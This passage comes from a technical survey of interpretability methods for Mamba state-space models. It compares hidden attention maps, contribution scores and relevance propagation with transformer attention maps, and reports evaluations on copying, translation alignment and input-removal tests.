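For token 2 this gives $0.905 \times (0.905 - 0.050) \times 1 = 0.774$. The calculation uses only the replacement's own coefficients and numbers from the forward pass that produced the map.

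### How much the coefficients matter in trained models

Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, present a method that freezes coefficients in Mamba-based video classifiers. To check what they were freezing, they processed one clip with some of its coefficients taken from another clip and compared the class scores with the first clip's normal scores. The two figures in each cell are for the video datasets Something-Something v2 and Kinetics-400.

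| Taken from the other clip | Correlation with the clip's own scores | Prediction matches the other clip's class |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.000 / 1.000 | 2% / 2% |
| Write and read coefficients | 0.758 / 0.773 | 0% / 0% |
| Step sizes | 0.351 / 0.371 | 2% / 0% |
| Output gate | 0.123 / 0.071 | 88% / 92% |

Replacing a clip's step sizes with those from another clip, while keeping its content unchanged, made the scores largely unlike the clip's own. Part of this drop in similarity may come from disruption, because no real clip would produce such a combination. The test covers only 40 pairs of clips per dataset and one architecture, and Trędowicz and colleagues present it as a check on their own method rather than a finding about Mamba in general.

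The output gate largely determined the predicted class, but the scores leave out each frame's effect on the gate's value. Trędowicz and colleagues find the gate's role reassuring because their method includes that value in every score. However, the value multiplies all the scores in a channel equally.

The write coefficients can also respond strongly to the input, so the step size is not always the coefficient that matters most. Bhattacharya (2026), in *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models*, measured which of the numbers in a channel's state carry its output, and found that they change between English prose, code and technical text. Holding the write coefficients at their average removed most of that change, while holding the step size at its average removed almost none. This result concerns the use of the state, so it does not contradict the video experiment.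 Neither study identifies individual tokens that wipe the state as token 2 does, so how often they occur in trained models is unknown.

### The same gap in softmax attention

Attention weights also depend on the input. Suppose three tokens have values 1, 0 and 1, and the current query gives them scores of 0, 3 and 0. Softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.045, 0.909 and 0.045, and the output is 0.091. If token 2's score falls to 0, each weight becomes one third and the output rises to 0.667. Token 2 contributes nothing in either case because its value is zero, but in the first case its key gave it a high score, which reduced the weights on the other two tokens.

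A transformer's attention map at least shows token 2's weight of 0.909. The contribution score, which corrects for tokens with large weights and tiny values, leaves that cell blank. Ali and colleagues describe an earlier relevance method for transformers that would also miss token 2, because it treats softmax as a constant and passes relevance only through the values.

The effect of a small change in a token's score $s_k$ is

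$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial s_k} = \alpha_k\,(v_k - y)$$

so a token with almost no attention weight can have almost no effect through a slightly different key. Mamba has no such limit, because the decay term multiplies the whole stored state, however small the token's own coefficient is. *A Theoretical Analysis of Mamba's Training Dynamics* (2026) draws a similar contrast between attention's additive weighting and Mamba's multiplicative gating.

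### Does freezing work better in practice?

The removal tests are evidence for freezing the coefficients. In the experiments of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, gradient times input, which includes an input's effect on the coefficients, ranked inputs hardly better than chance. On film reviews with the smallest Mamba model, it scored 0.078, compared with −0.012 for a random ranking. Two methods based on hidden attention maps scored 0.657 and 1.190, and MambaLRP scored 1.978. In the ablation described in the previous section, most of MambaLRP's advantage came from the freezing rule. In a similar test on three video datasets, READ beat integrated gradients, another method without frozen coefficients, on all three.

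These results support freezing coefficients when the aim is to rank the inputs that supplied the evidence. But gradient times input is a weak baseline, because it counts products more than once and uses the slope at a single point, where a reset appears to have little effect.

A fairer comparison needs a method that credits that effect without relying on the raw gradient. *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, presents one for VMamba, an image classifier. The method explains the difference between the model's score for an image and its score for a reference image, such as random noise. When several factors of a product differ between the two images, it divides their joint effect equally. In a removal test that replaced pixels with the mean colour, it scored 4.16 on the smaller model and 3.81 on the larger one, compared with 3.88 and 3.72 for MambaLRP.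 The two methods scored about the same when the test used blurred pixels instead. A method can therefore score well without freezing, but the comparison doesn't isolate the value of crediting the coefficients, because the methods also differ in their use of a reference.

Removal tests also average over many inputs. A frozen map would score badly on the three-token sequence, because removing the token it ranks least important changes the output most. If such tokens were common and had large effects in film reviews or photographs, MambaLRP's average score would probably be lower. Its high score therefore suggests that they are uncommon there or have little effect. But the score is little evidence about a particular token, or about a task that requires the model to discard what it has stored, such as counting the current run of ones.

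Kakati and Puhan also tested whether relevance predicts the result of an intervention. They reset the step-size, write and read coefficients in one block to their reference values, left the rest of the computation unchanged, and measured the change in the class score. The relevance assigned to those coefficients did not predict this change, with a rank correlation between −0.12 and −0.01, depending on the reference. The correlation was higher for the content written to the state, between 0.29 and 0.39. In a separate check with tiny changes to the input, relevance and intervention agreed to within 0.14%, so the disagreement arises when the changes are large.

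MambaLIFT's scores added up almost perfectly to the difference being explained, but many different maps can do that. When Kakati and Puhan credited the three factors of the write term one after another instead of symmetrically, the total stayed the same, but the rank correlation with the original map fell to between 0.83 and 0.85. They also planted four bugs in their code, and one of them left the total correct. Checking that a map reproduces the output is still worthwhile, but it can't show that the map divides the credit correctly.

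### In deeper layers, position $j$ is no longer token $j$

Each column of a map stands for a position. In the first layer, the vector at position 3 comes from token 3, apart from what the convolution adds from neighbouring tokens. After that layer, it also contains what the recurrence added.

In the version of the example with the neutral token in the middle, the first layer's output at position 3 is 0.919, of which 0.819 comes from token 1. The skip connection adds the original input of 1, so the second layer receives 1.919, of which 43% comes from token 1. If the second layer's map has a single bright cell at position 3, a reader will attribute all of that input to token 3. With the original token 2 instead of the neutral one, token 1's share is only 4%, yet the second layer's map could look the same.

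The dependence on the input also extends to more tokens in deeper layers. In the first layer, the step size at position 3 depends on token 3 and its close neighbours. The second layer computes it from a vector that may contain information from every earlier token, so token 1 can affect how much of the state the layer erases at position 3.

In the video classifier of Trędowicz and colleagues, the first block changed the vector at the position the classifier reads by 97% of its length, and the median block changed it by 23.8%. These figures show how far a vector can move from its starting point, but they do not separate what came from other positions. READ's split is exact within each block, but to reach the class score it treats later blocks as passing each contribution along unchanged. Trędowicz and colleagues acknowledge that the result is only an approximation for the whole network. Rollout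 follows information from layer to layer, but it uses frozen coefficients in every layer, so it misses each layer's resets.

### Measurements to put beside the map

An exact map gives the size of each coefficient in a layer for a given sequence. Multiplying the coefficients by the inputs also gives each position's share of the layer's output. This is enough to find a fault in an implementation, or to show that the layer kept a position's contents until a later step.

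A strip of decay factors under the map, with one value per position, helps locate resets. Where a factor is close to zero and the state was not already empty, the replacement formula gives the reset's effect on that layer's output. Testing claim (b), that the forecast depends on the reset, requires replacing the entry in the input and rerunning the whole model with recomputed coefficients. A rerun with the old coefficients would leave out the entry's effect on them, as the map does.

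The same rerun tests the token rather than the position, because it changes the token before any layer has mixed it with others. Altering a vector halfway through the network tests the position, as does a knockout like the one in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025), which uses the hidden attention form to cut the connection between two positions. If replacing breakfast changes the forecast but cutting the 9:00 cell in a late layer does not, the information may have reached noon through another position or another layer.

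## Setting the map beside a transformer's attention map

Researchers often place a hidden attention map next to a transformer's attention map and conclude that the two models use past inputs in similar or different ways. Some of the similarities and differences between the maps come from the formulas used to compute them and would appear even in untrained models. The choice of colour scale can create others.

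### What differs before any learning

*Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* (2026) sets Mamba-2's formula beside the transformer's, with the read and write coefficients again in the roles of query and key. If $Z_i$ is the sum of the exponentials in row $i$, the entries are

$$\text{softmax: } \frac{1}{Z_i}\exp\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}\right), \qquad \text{Mamba-2: } \left(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i} a_k\right)\left(C_i\cdot \Delta_j B_j\right)$$

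The transformer divides by $Z_i$, so the entries of a row are positive shares of a fixed total. Mamba-2 multiplies by the decay between the two positions and doesn't divide by a total. An entry of 0.3 in a softmax row is 30% of that row's weight, but in a hidden attention row it could be the largest entry or the smallest, and entries can also be negative.

Decay shapes the map even in an untrained model. Suppose the queries and keys carry no information, so that every pair matches equally well. A transformer then gives each of the 32 positions visible from position 32 a weight of 1/32. A state-space layer with a decay factor of 0.9 at every step has coefficients in the ratio 1 to 0.35 to 0.04 at distances of 0, 10 and 30. Its map has a bright band along the diagonal, although the layer has learned no more than the transformer.

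The transformer's map has a built-in pattern too. The causal mask leaves one visible position in the first row, two in the second, and so on, so early columns receive more weight even when attention is uniform within each row. In that case, the first token receives an average of 12.7% of the weight over 32 rows and 0.7% over 1,024 rows. A bright first column in a short prompt may therefore come from the mask alone.

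The size of the state also limits the rows a state-space channel can produce. If the state is a single number, the morning's inputs affect the afternoon only through that number's value at noon. Across the morning's columns, the rows for 12:05 and 12:10 therefore differ only by a common factor. With $N$ numbers in the state, the morning part of every afternoon row is a combination of the same $N$ patterns. A transformer head can give most of its weight to 9:00 in one row and to 10:30 in the next, which a channel with a one-number state cannot do.

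The number of maps also differs. Ali and colleagues compare a small Vision Mamba with 384 channels per layer to a transformer of similar size with three heads. Comparing one head with the average of 384 channels means comparing a single map with a mixture in which positive and negative coefficients may have cancelled.

### A published comparison

Zimerman and colleagues show maps from Mamba, RWKV, Griffin and a transformer side by side, for a 32-token prompt and at 25%, 50% and 75% of each model's depth. They report that the Mamba, RWKV and Griffin maps resemble those of transformers. To make the figure clearer, they applied softmax to each row of the transformer's matrices and min-max scaling to the absolute values of the other models' matrices. Min-max scaling subtracts the smallest value and divides by the range, so the results run from 0 to 1.

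The two treatments can rank the same numbers differently. Take the row (0.6, −0.5, 0.1):

| Treatment | First position | Second position | Third position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max scaling of absolute values | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Softmax | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.31 |

The second and third positions swap places. Softmax keeps the order of the signed numbers, so −0.5 comes last, whereas taking absolute values puts it a close second.

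Each treatment suits the numbers it was designed for. In a transformer, −0.5 is a score, and a low score gives a position little weight. In a state-space layer, −0.5 is a coefficient, and the layer subtracts half of that input. Applying softmax to both maps would therefore not make the comparison fair. In the state-space row (0.6, 0, 0.1), it would give the second position a weight of 0.25, although that position contributes nothing.

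Min-max scaling also hides how large the entries are. The row (0.006, −0.005, 0.001) comes out as (1, 0.8, 0) again, so a row of tiny entries looks as strong as a row of large ones. Softmax turns those small numbers into three nearly equal weights. Scaling a whole map at once sets each cell's brightness relative to the map's largest entry, but weak maps still look as bright as strong ones.

Ali and colleagues used the same pair of treatments in an earlier figure, with better-matched models. They compared a 130-million-parameter Mamba model with Pythia-160M, a transformer trained on the same text collection. They also found the maps similar, but warned that some diffuse columns in the Mamba maps have little activity before normalisation.

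These figures show only that a Mamba layer can have sizeable coefficients away from the diagonal, and that in the examples this was more visible in deeper layers. The trend with depth is the safer finding because it comes from comparing layers of one model whose maps were processed the same way, but it gives little information about the size of the coefficients, only about where they lie within each map. The empty upper triangle is not evidence that the models behave similarly, because the map of any model that reads from left to right has one. The similarity between the maps also does not show that the models favour the same tokens, since the scaling can change which token ranks second.

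Bae, Acun and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models*, emphasise a difference instead. They describe Mamba as inherently biased towards nearby positions, and say that global attention in early layers tends to spread evenly over all earlier positions. This is compatible with the reported likeness, because a map can have sizeable coefficients away from the diagonal and still favour recent positions. But heatmaps scaled differently cannot show how much more one model favours recent positions than the other.

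### Attention sinks

A transformer's raw attention weights are a poor standard for judging another model's map, partly because of attention sinks. According to a common explanation in the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), softmax has to distribute all of a row's weight even when no earlier position is relevant. A head with nothing to retrieve can then put the weight on a position that adds little to its output, often the first token. The survey lists sinks in language models, image transformers and models that combine text with images.

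*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) tests this explanation on a task where the model must respond only at a trigger token. It proves that a single-layer softmax model with low error must form a strong sink at all non-trigger positions. In 1,000 test sequences with the trigger at position 8, the trained model put almost all its weight on position 1 at every other position. A model with ReLU attention, which does not force the weights to sum to one, reached comparable accuracy with weights near zero on position 1. This is good evidence that normalisation can cause sinks, though the task is small and artificial.

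Sinks are common in trained language models. In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) counted the Pythia heads that give the opening token more than 10% of their attention on average. In the middle and later layers, these were 15% to 97% of each layer's heads. Jiang and Zhang also cite an experiment by Qiu and colleagues in which a gate after the attention operation cut average first-token attention from 46.7% to 4.8%, so one design choice can make the first columns of two transformers' attention maps very different.

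Some recent transformers have a built-in alternative to a sink. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) gives the formula:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\exp(s)+\sum_{\ell\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_\ell/\sqrt d)}$$

The learned number $s$ acts as the score of an imaginary position with no value vector. If three real positions and the imaginary one all have a score of 0, each real position gets a weight of 0.25, and the visible row sums to 0.75. Rescaling the row to sum to 1 would hide the imaginary position's weight of 0.25.

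In *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*, Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026) found a pattern similar to attention sinks in the hidden attention maps of Falcon-Mamba-7B, which suggests that normalisation is not the only cause of sinks. Concentration on the first token grew with depth and dominated the last layers. They sampled 200 of the 4,096 channels in each layer and used a threshold of 0.3 to decide whether a channel had a sink. In a softmax row, 0.3 is a share of the total, but Mamba's rows are signed and have no fixed total, so the meaning of 0.3 depends on how the researchers rescale them. Their percentages are therefore not directly comparable with a transformer's.

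They also offer a mathematical explanation. In an idealised Mamba with infinitely many tiny layers, they prove that the later tokens' vectors almost always converge to the direction of the first token's vector or its opposite. The proof assumes that all channels share the same decay and step size, places conditions on the read and write coefficients, and leaves out the convolution and the gate. The theorem makes it plausible that the first token attracts later ones, but it concerns the directions of vectors, whereas the map shows coefficients. If the vectors at different positions become alike, the coefficients matter less, because mixing similar vectors in different proportions gives similar results.

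Jiang and Zhang looked for sinks in the step size instead, defining a "state sink" as an unusually large step size at boundary tokens, such as the opening token and line breaks. They found state sinks in every Mamba model they tested and attribute them to Mamba's gating, which does not require values to sum to a fixed total. In Mamba-1, the share of channels that respond this way specifically to the opening token rose from 19.4% in the smallest model to 29.4% in the largest.

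A large step at the opening token writes that token strongly into the state, which can brighten the map's first column. A large step at a line break also clears the state's earlier contents, as token 2 does in the three-token example, and this darkens the first column in every later row. A model can therefore have strong state sinks without a bright first column.

Different measures can pick out largely different channels and heads. Jiang and Zhang compared those identified by their own definition with the top 10% on each of four related measures. They had predicted an overlap above 0.4 for at least three of the four, where 1 means identical sets, but the overlaps were between 0.07 and 0.15, a little above the chance level of about 0.05. A claim that "Mamba has sinks" should therefore name its measure, so that it can be compared with the same claim about a transformer.

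These state sinks also seem to matter for performance. When Jiang and Zhang silenced the units that respond to the opening token, the largest Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 models, which had found a hidden fact in all 30 texts, found it in none. Anyone reading a Mamba map should therefore not simply drop the first column as an artefact.

### Counting the values as well as the weights

Even without a sink, an attention weight shows only how much of a value vector the head takes. It doesn't show how large that vector is. Kobayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the weighted, transformed vector instead:

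$$\lVert \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j)\rVert$$

Here $f$ applies the value and output matrices. Suppose a glucose transformer gives the first reading of the day a weight of 0.8 and breakfast a weight of 0.05. If their transformed vectors have lengths of 0.05 and 2, their contributions have lengths of 0.04 and 0.10, so breakfast contributes 2.5 times as much as the first reading with one sixteenth of the weight.

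*AnswerMap* (2026) gives a recent example of raw attention weights doing badly, in models that answer questions about pictures. The researchers asked a model to point to an object and checked whether its attention map was high at that point. A random map would score 0.5 on average, but the attention map from the best layer scored 0.38. They also deleted the eighth of the picture that the map rated highest. On questions about text in pictures, this changed 18.8% of the correct answers, compared with 8.2% for a random region. On general questions, it changed 3.0%, compared with 4.5% for a random region. Disagreement with an attention map like this one would not be evidence against a Mamba map.

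A contribution score provides a common measure for the two architectures. For a transformer with several heads, Pitorro and Treviso write the vector that position $j$ adds at position $i$ as

$$T_i(x_j)=\sum_h W_o^h A_{ij}^h W_v^h\,\mathrm{LN}(x_j)+\delta_{ij}\,x_i$$

$A_{ij}^h$ is the attention weight in head $h$, $W_v^h$ and $W_o^h$ are the value and output matrices, and LN rescales the incoming vector. The last term is the skip connection. It appears only on the diagonal, where $\delta_{ij}$ equals 1. The contribution score is the length of $T_i(x_j)$. LATIM, described earlier, produces the same kind of vector for Mamba:

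| Part of the calculation | Transformer | Mamba-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Content at position $j$ | Value vector | Projected input after convolution and SiLU |
| Mixing coefficient | One weight per head | One signed coefficient per channel |
| Scaling after mixing | None | Gate at position $i$ |
| Combining the parts | Output matrix, then a sum over heads | Output matrix |
| Skip connection | Included on the diagonal | Left out |
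| Sum of the contributions | Exact apart from biases | Approximate if SiLU acts on each piece separately |

Both calculations produce a vector as wide as the layer's output, so the number of heads or channels no longer matters. However, they treat the skip connection differently. The transformer's formula includes a complete copy of the incoming vector, so using both formulas unchanged makes the transformer's diagonal brighter. The simplest remedy is to leave $\delta_{ij}x_i$ out of the transformer's score. Mamba's $D x_t$, a multiple of the current input, should stay because it is part of the layer.

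Both scores use frozen coefficients, so neither credits a token for suppressing or erasing the others.

### A like-for-like comparison

The following procedure combines ideas from the literature with controls that follow from the arithmetic above. It is not an established standard.

1. Give both models the same text, split into the same tokens. If one model splits "breakfast" into two tokens and the other does not, their columns do not line up. Add an opening marker to both inputs or to neither, because a sink often forms there.
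2. Choose models with the same training data and similar size, and compare layers at the same relative depth.
3. Compute the same contribution score for both, and treat the skip connection in the same way.
4. Apply the same scaling to both. Dividing each score by its row total gives shares, but record the total as well, since the shares hide it.
5. Subtract each model's distance baseline.
6. Repeat the analysis on randomly initialised copies of both models.
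7. Measure how well the two maps agree on the ranking of positions, separately for short, medium and long distances.

The second step involves compromises, because no two models can match in every respect. Bae and colleagues calculate that, in their one-billion-parameter models, a Mamba block has 25 million parameters and a transformer block has 10 million, so two models with equal numbers of these blocks would differ in size. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* trains models with several kinds of mixing layer and keeps the number of layers, vector width and head size as close as possible, with only small adjustments to keep the total number of parameters similar.

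The distance baseline in step 5 is the average score at each separation over many texts:

$$b(d)=\text{average of } s_{ij} \text{ over all cells with } i-j=d, \qquad r_{ij}=s_{ij}-b(i-j)$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the scaled contribution score and $r_{ij}$ is what remains after the subtraction. Suppose a state-space model and a transformer both forecast glucose, and both give breakfast a 2% share of the noon row, 36 readings later. The two cells look identical before subtraction. If the state-space model usually gives 0.5% at that distance and the transformer usually gives 2%, breakfast stands out only in the state-space model after subtraction.

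Subtracting the baseline also provides a check on the code. In a state-space layer with fixed coefficients, each coefficient depends only on distance, so the coefficient map should be zero everywhere after subtraction. The layer's contribution scores can still vary because the inputs vary.

Shares get smaller in later rows because the same total is spread over more positions, so the baseline should come from rows of similar length. The baseline does not remove a sink, which stays in one column while its distance from the current position changes with each row. The first column is therefore best reported separately.

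Untrained copies of the two models, with random weights, show how much agreement the architectures produce without training. If the trained models agree no more than these copies do, their agreement is no evidence that they have learned similar behaviour. A second transformer, trained from a different random start, gives a useful upper reference, because there is little reason to expect a Mamba to match the first transformer more closely than another transformer does.

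Ranking within distance bands prevents a shared preference for recent positions from passing for agreement about content. The table shows two maps of four earlier positions:

| Distance | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 11 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 12 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Across all four positions, Kendall's $\tau$, the rank measure that Jain and Wallace used, is 0.33. The maps show some agreement overall only because both give higher values to recent positions. Within the near pair and within the far pair, they rank the positions in opposite orders, so $\tau$ is −1 in each. In real data, each band needs many positions, because rankings of two or three are mostly noise.

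Comparing every Mamba layer with every transformer layer and reporting the best match will overstate the agreement. With 48 layers in one model and 12 in the other, that match is the best of 576 pairs. Comparing layers at relative depths fixed in advance avoids this, as does choosing the pair on one set of texts and measuring agreement on another.

High agreement after all these steps would show that the two layers draw on the same positions, but not that the models' outputs depend on them. Testing that requires changing the inputs or cutting the connections.

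### Hybrid models

A hybrid model contains both attention layers and state-space layers, which removes several of the matching problems. Both kinds of layer learn from the same data, process the same tokens and add their outputs to the same residual stream, the vector passed from layer to layer at each position. The lengths of their contribution vectors are therefore in the same units, whereas a length of 0.3 in one model has no fixed relation to a length of 0.3 in a separate model.

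In most hybrids the two kinds of layer alternate, so they still sit at different depths and receive different inputs. The fairest comparison is between neighbouring layers. The *Granite 4.0 Mamba-2 Interpretability Tool* lets users look at such pairs in a hybrid with 28 Mamba-2 layers and four transformer layers. It draws the two kinds in different colour palettes, which helps users tell them apart but makes brightness hard to compare. Maps meant for comparison should use the same palette and scale.

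Other hybrids run attention and state-space heads in parallel within a layer, so both receive the same input. *Hymba* (2024) presents a small language model of this type and divides the weight in its maps by the kind of token it falls on: the current token, the opening token, other real tokens, and special learned tokens at the start of every input. Compared with the attention heads, the state-space heads gave more weight to the current token and less to other tokens. Differences in training data or depth cannot explain this contrast, but differences in how researchers normalise the maps could.

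The contrast may also arise because attention heads in the same layer can retrieve distant tokens, so there is less need for the state-space heads to learn to do so. In a pure Mamba, which has no attention heads, the state-space heads might carry information further. A hybrid is therefore useful for comparing the two mechanisms as they work together, but is a weaker guide to how each behaves alone.

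The maps also don't show how much the model uses each kind of head. Bae and colleagues built a 12-layer parallel hybrid that combines the attention and Mamba outputs with weights that sum to one. Its early layers, especially the first, gave more weight to Mamba, while layers 6 and 7 gave more to attention. The weights also varied from token to token. In the samples they examined, layer 6 relied on attention for retrieving keywords and predicting numbers, and layer 7 relied on Mamba for completing words split into pieces. The model was small and early in its training, so these details may not hold elsewhere. In any such model, though, each map should be multiplied by its weight, because the pattern in an attention map has little effect where Mamba supplies most of the output.

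Attention layers may also change the state-space layers around them. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) tracks the largest value in the first token's vector through 24-layer models that have 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 or 24 full attention layers. It reports spikes in this value just before attention layers. A linear layer in front of an attention layer may therefore process the first token differently from one in a model without attention. This design would also be useful for studying heatmaps, because it varies the number of attention layers while keeping the model family and size constant.

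### Distilled models

Distillation trains one model to imitate another. Bae and colleagues list several methods that use it to convert parts of a trained transformer into linear layers. One of them, MOHAWK, by Bick and co-authors (2024), trains a state-space layer to produce a matrix close to the transformer's attention matrix for the same input. The cells of the two matrices can then be compared without min-max scaling, because each cell in the state-space layer's matrix is trained to match an attention weight.

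The distance that remains after such training shows which attention patterns the state-space layer did not reproduce. Suppose a head gives all its weight to 9:00 in one afternoon row and to 10:30 in the next. A channel with a one-number state can match either row and leave the other blank, but not match both. A larger state removes this obstacle, so the remaining distance depends on the size of the state as well as the training.

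Because training aimed to make these maps similar, their similarity is not evidence that separately trained models would develop similar maps. But it makes the pair useful for testing the comparison procedure. If the matrices are still close at the end of training, applying the steps above to the coefficients should give high agreement for the distilled pair and much lower agreement for untrained models. If the procedure can't distinguish these two cases, it isn't ready to be used on a pair whose similarity is unknown.

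## Checking a map against known answers and by removing inputs

Two maps can agree closely and both be wrong about their models, so testing a map requires a fact about the model that does not come from the map. One way is to train the model on a task where only certain positions hold the answer, then check whether the map marks those positions. The other is to remove inputs in the order of importance the map gives them and measure how the output changes.

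### Copying a string

Pitorro and Treviso used a copying task because the source of each output character is known. They trained eight-layer Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 models with 13 million parameters to read 50 characters and a separator, then repeat the characters. To write the 17th character, a model needs the 17th character of the source. With copied characters as rows and source characters as columns, a faithful map should show a bright diagonal.

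The exact position of the diagonal is less certain. The model predicts the 17th character while processing the 16th, and the short convolution in each block mixes every source character into the next few positions. Pitorro and Treviso therefore counted three neighbouring diagonals as correct. In a 50-by-50 grid, these diagonals cover 148 of the 2,500 cells, or about 6%.

They scored the maps with three measures. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct cell has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so a random map gets 0.5. Average precision is calculated from the cells ranked from highest to lowest score, and it depends mostly on how many of the top cells are correct. A random map would get about 0.06 on the grid above. Recall at K is the share of the correct cells that are among the K highest-scoring cells.

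| Model | Method | AUC | Average precision | Recall at K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | Hidden attention map | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Mamba-1 | MambaLRP | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Mamba-1 | LATIM, norm | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Mamba-1 | LATIM, ALTI | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Mamba-2 | Hidden attention map | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Mamba-2 | LATIM, norm | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Mamba-2 | LATIM, ALTI | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

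On Mamba-2, LATIM's norm score has an average precision of 0.86, against 0.49 for the hidden attention map. The gap is much smaller on Mamba-1, at 0.41 against 0.36, so citations of the large improvement should specify Mamba-2.

The test assumes that the model looks back at each source character from the position where it writes the copy. A model could instead collect the string in the separator's vector in an early layer and read it from there in a later layer. A faithful map of the later layer would have a bright separator column and no diagonal, so it would score badly.

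Pitorro and Treviso had some reason to expect a diagonal, because they gave one layer starting values designed to help Mamba copy. But they took the maps from the layer where they had seen the copying happen, and they justify choosing three diagonals by the learned pattern visible in the maps. The expected pattern is therefore based partly on the maps it is used to check. Changing one source character and rerunning the model would provide independent evidence. If only the matching copied character changes, the model depends on that source character, although this wouldn't show which layer carries the information.

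### Word alignment in translation

Translation provides a looser kind of known answer. In one of Pitorro and Treviso's examples, the German sentence "Es wäre gut, wenn wir diese Initiative unterstützen könnten" becomes "It would be helpful if we could support this initiative". The English "could" corresponds to "könnten", the last German word, so the map should have a bright cell far from the diagonal.

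The alignment error rate compares the word pairs that a map picks out, $A$, with the pairs in a reference, $S$. When every reference pair is certain, it is

$$\mathrm{AER} = 1 - \frac{2\,|A \cap S|}{|A| + |S|}$$

If the map and the reference each have ten pairs and share five, the error rate is 0.5. The table gives the results for models that Pitorro and Treviso fine-tuned for translation, tested on GoldAlign, a set of German–English sentences with reference alignments.

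| Method | Layers used | Mamba-1, 130M | Mamba-1, 370M | Mamba-2, 130M | Mamba-2, 370M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden attention map | Best one | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| LATIM, norm | Best one | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| LATIM, ALTI | Best one | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| LATIM, ALTI-Logit | All | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| MambaLRP | All | 0.50 | 0.47 | – | – |

The hidden attention map and LATIM's norm score were both scored at their best layer, but their error rates on the small Mamba-1 were 0.84 and 0.46, so choosing the best layer does not explain that difference. It may explain the much smaller difference between LATIM's norm score and MambaLRP, which covers the whole model and so involves no choice of layer. On a second German–English test set, however, MambaLRP did clearly worse than LATIM's norm score, at 0.65 against 0.47. The reference pairs for that set came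 from AwesomeAlign, a neural alignment program, so the comparison partly measures agreement with another model.

Even a perfect reference records only which words mean the same thing, and a translation model may need other words as well. For example, a model might use both "gut" and "Initiative" to choose "helpful" as the translation of "gut". A map that marked both words would then be more faithful to the model than one that marked only "gut", but it would have a higher error rate.

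### Removing inputs in order of importance

A removal test needs no answer key, only a ranking of the inputs. Suppose four inputs raise a glucose forecast by 6, 3, 1 and 0 mg/dL, and their effects simply add up. We remove them one at a time, first in the order of a perfect map and then in the reverse order, and record how much of the total rise of 10 mg/dL remains:

| Inputs removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
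|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Least relevant first | 10 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 0 |

With a good map, the first curve falls early and the second stays high for as long as possible. If the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, the areas under the two curves are 2.5 and 7.5, and the map's score is the difference, 5. A map that swapped the top two inputs would score 3.5. Random orders score zero on average.

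Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used this difference to compare explanation methods for Mamba. Their curves show the model's raw score (logit) for the class it originally predicted. The Medical BIOS dataset contains short biographies that the model sorts into five medical occupations. Rollout and Mamba attribution start from the hidden attention maps of Ali and colleagues, and Mamba attribution also weights the maps by gradients. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over 30 noisy copies of the input.

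| Method | Mamba, 130M | Mamba, 1.4B | Mamba, 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.044 | −0.014 | −0.037 |
| Gradient times input | 0.200 | −0.634 | −1.434 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.296 | 1.065 | 1.937 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.661 | −2.300 | −1.908 |
| Rollout | 2.228 | 1.076 | 2.241 |
| Mamba attribution | 3.126 | 3.006 | 5.326 |
| MambaLRP | 3.906 | 4.234 | 7.083 |

MambaLRP, which propagates relevance through Mamba with frozen coefficients, has the highest score in every column. It also scored highest on the other three text datasets and on ImageNet. The random ranking scores close to zero, as expected.

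SmoothGrad shows that a method can pass on one model and fail on a similar one. It beats integrated gradients on the smallest model, which has 130 million parameters, but its score is strongly negative on the two larger ones. This means that removing the words it ranked lowest did more damage than removing those it ranked highest.

The comparison has two limitations. For the language models, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues wrote their own versions of rollout and Mamba attribution because no code was available. Both versions used maps of the recurrence alone, without the convolution and gate that Zimerman and colleagues later added to the formula. The results therefore do not show how MambaLRP compares with the fuller map. On ImageNet, the researchers chose among eight variants of MambaLRP using the same score they used to evaluate it. The choice made little difference, since the plain version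 scored 4.684 and the chosen one 4.715, compared with 2.676 for Mamba attribution.

### Mamba and a vision transformer on ImageNet

Zimerman and colleagues ran a similar test on image classifiers, but measured accuracy, the percentage of images still classified correctly. They masked from 10% to 90% of the pixels and report the area under each accuracy curve separately. The last column gives the mIoU measure described earlier, the overlap between the heatmap and the object's outline, for a separate set of images with known outlines.

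| Method | Map | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Overlap with object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw map | Mamba, recurrence only | 17.3 | 34.0 | 45.1 |
| Raw map | Mamba, full block | 13.3 | 47.7 | 47.3 |
| Raw map | Transformer | 20.7 | 40.8 | 36.9 |
| Rollout | Mamba, recurrence only | 18.8 | 41.9 | 51.5 |
| Rollout | Mamba, full block | 12.8 | 50.0 | 58.5 |
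| Rollout | Transformer | 20.6 | 43.5 | 47.9 |
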